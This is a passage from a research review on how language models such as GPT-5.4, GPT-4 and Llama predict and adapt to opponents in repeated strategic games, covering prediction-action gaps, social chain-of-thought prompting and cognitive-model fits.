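In another test, replacing GPT-5.4's own report with the opponent's true belief raised the share of decisions in which the model chose the best action from 66.7% to 96.3% (36 to 52 of 54) and reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other games, so the content of the belief mattered, not just the presence of a number.

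Using a supplied belief takes little inference, however. If a hider expects the seeker to search left, it will probably hide on the right, and the seeker should search there. The difficult part is working out what the hider expects, and the prompt already included that information. The gain shows that a poor estimate of the opponent's belief made GPT-5.4's forecasts worse, but the test covered only six recorded games and doesn't show how many points the model would gain in live play.

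To vary the information Qwen2.5-7B had about the opponent's type, the researchers first trained it to forecast action probabilities from records with a description of the opponent. The description gave the opponent's order, settings and starting state, but not its update rules. They then removed the description and tried two kinds of further training.

| Training | Forecast error with description | Forecast error without |
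|---|---|---|
| Original training, always with description | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Further training, always with description | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Further training, description in half the examples | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Without the description, the original model's typical error rose from about 11 percentage points to 23. Further training with the description omitted from half of the examples recovered part of the lost accuracy, mainly for 1-ToM and 2-ToM opponents, but made forecasts for 0-ToM opponents worse. In Bayesian terms, the description replaces a prior over several learning rules with certainty about one. The original model was always given the description in training, so it did not need to learn to identify the rule, just as the transformer that Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept in 2021 did not need to learn to infer concepts.

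The player's moves in these training and test records followed a wave-like pattern that the researchers had set in advance. The opponent adapted to the player, but the player never responded to the opponent. The study didn't test these forecasting models in live play, which could produce quite different records.

One-shot games offer further evidence that models can use a belief they are given. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told models how many steps ahead an opponent reasons and checked whether they chose the best response. In one game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who expects a request for 20 should therefore request 19, and one who expects 19 should request 18. Most of the models followed this kind of reasoning to considerable depth, and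 reasoning models did best.

In a number-guessing game with an unspecified opponent, most models stopped reasoning after three or four steps, although they could have gone further. They also varied their depth with the opponent's identity. OpenAI's o3 typically reasoned two steps ahead against a human but went straight to the equilibrium against an expert. This suggests a prior about different kinds of player. Each game lasted one round, so the models had no earlier moves from which to update that prior.

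### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Earlier models struggled even with the step that GPT-5.4 managed well. In *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguished "literal" theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting to that agent. They measured adaptation by regret, the payoff lost per round compared with the best possible play.

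The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Llama-2-70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, about what random play would produce. Playing the best response to its own predictions would have cut this to 0.05. The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, and the prediction prompt only required the model to continue a repetitive list. Another model, Mixtral, fell from 96.7% to 59.6% accuracy when the researchers phrased the prediction as a question. High accuracy in the list format may therefore reflect pattern completion more than a belief the model could use elsewhere.

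Even when told the partner's next move, Llama-3-70B still had a regret of 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

Partners that reacted to the model's moves were even harder to play against. In another version, the partner always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. This rule is easy to exploit once a player recognises it, and the learning program had a regret of 0.21. The language models had regrets of 0.90 to 1.30, whatever the prompt, so most did no better than random play. They also predicted the partner's moves much less accurately, so asking for a prediction first no longer helped much.

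Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found the same gap between prediction and action when GPT-4 played a coordination game. If both players choose the first option, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner 7; if both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed; otherwise neither gets anything. The partner alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, while alternating with the partner would earn 85. When asked to predict the partner's choices, GPT-4 was correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it observed the same game between two other players.

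Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain of thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5. In games with 195 people, it coordinated with its partners more often than it did without the prompt, and more of them thought they were playing with a human. The prompt seems to have led the model to use a prediction it could already make. But an alternating partner follows a fixed schedule whatever the model does, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle partners that learn.

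### Reading beliefs from choices

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of prompt against opponents that do learn, in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their inspection game, the model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who can inspect or not. The program tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what the employee expects.

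Asking for a prediction before the model acted raised payoffs for all three models tested this way. DeepSeek's average rose from 18.0 to 25.1 cents per round and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse.

DeepSeek probably improved because it became harder to predict. It chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds without the extra step, compared with 40% with it. At the lower rate, an employer that tracks choices would quickly learn to inspect. Varying moves can help a player against an opponent that learns, even when the player's reasons for varying them are wrong.

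Sohail and colleagues also fitted cognitive models to the choices. These are formulas for how a player might learn, such as by repeating rewarded actions, tracking the opponent's habits, or also anticipating the opponent's reactions. When the prompt included the prediction step, a formula that tracks the opponent best fitted each language model's choices. Even without that step, the most sophisticated formula best fitted GPT-5's choices, as it did people's.

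The best of several formulas can still describe a player badly. Reward learning was the best formula for DeepSeek without the prediction step, but a player simulated with it worked in 66% of rounds, compared with DeepSeek's 1.4%. It is therefore essential to simulate play with each formula and compare it with the model's actual play, as the researchers did.

People and language models played rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at one of three depths, for 40 rounds each. Against deeper opponents, people scored slightly worse, DeepSeek much worse, and GPT-5 better. GPT-5 also scored higher than people at every depth. A formula fitted to GPT-5's choices suggested that the model adjusted correctly to all three depths, whereas the evidence that people did so was clear only for the simplest opponent. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because their prompts listed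 the last ten rounds, which people had to remember.

The "beliefs" in this analysis are the researchers' inferences from GPT-5's moves. Within each group, the relationship between more accurate fitted beliefs and higher scores was weak and could have been due to chance. A clearer relationship would have made the fitted beliefs stronger evidence. The formula also gave no clear belief in 45% of rounds.

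GPT-5's success is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor belief reports because the two models were tested differently. GPT-5 reasoned in writing during live play, and the study measured its choices, not its forecasts. GPT-5.4 reasoned only about recorded games, which were a quarter as long. A direct comparison would require one model to reason during play and to state both its forecast and the opponent's belief before every move. It would also need newer models, since none of these studies tested GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
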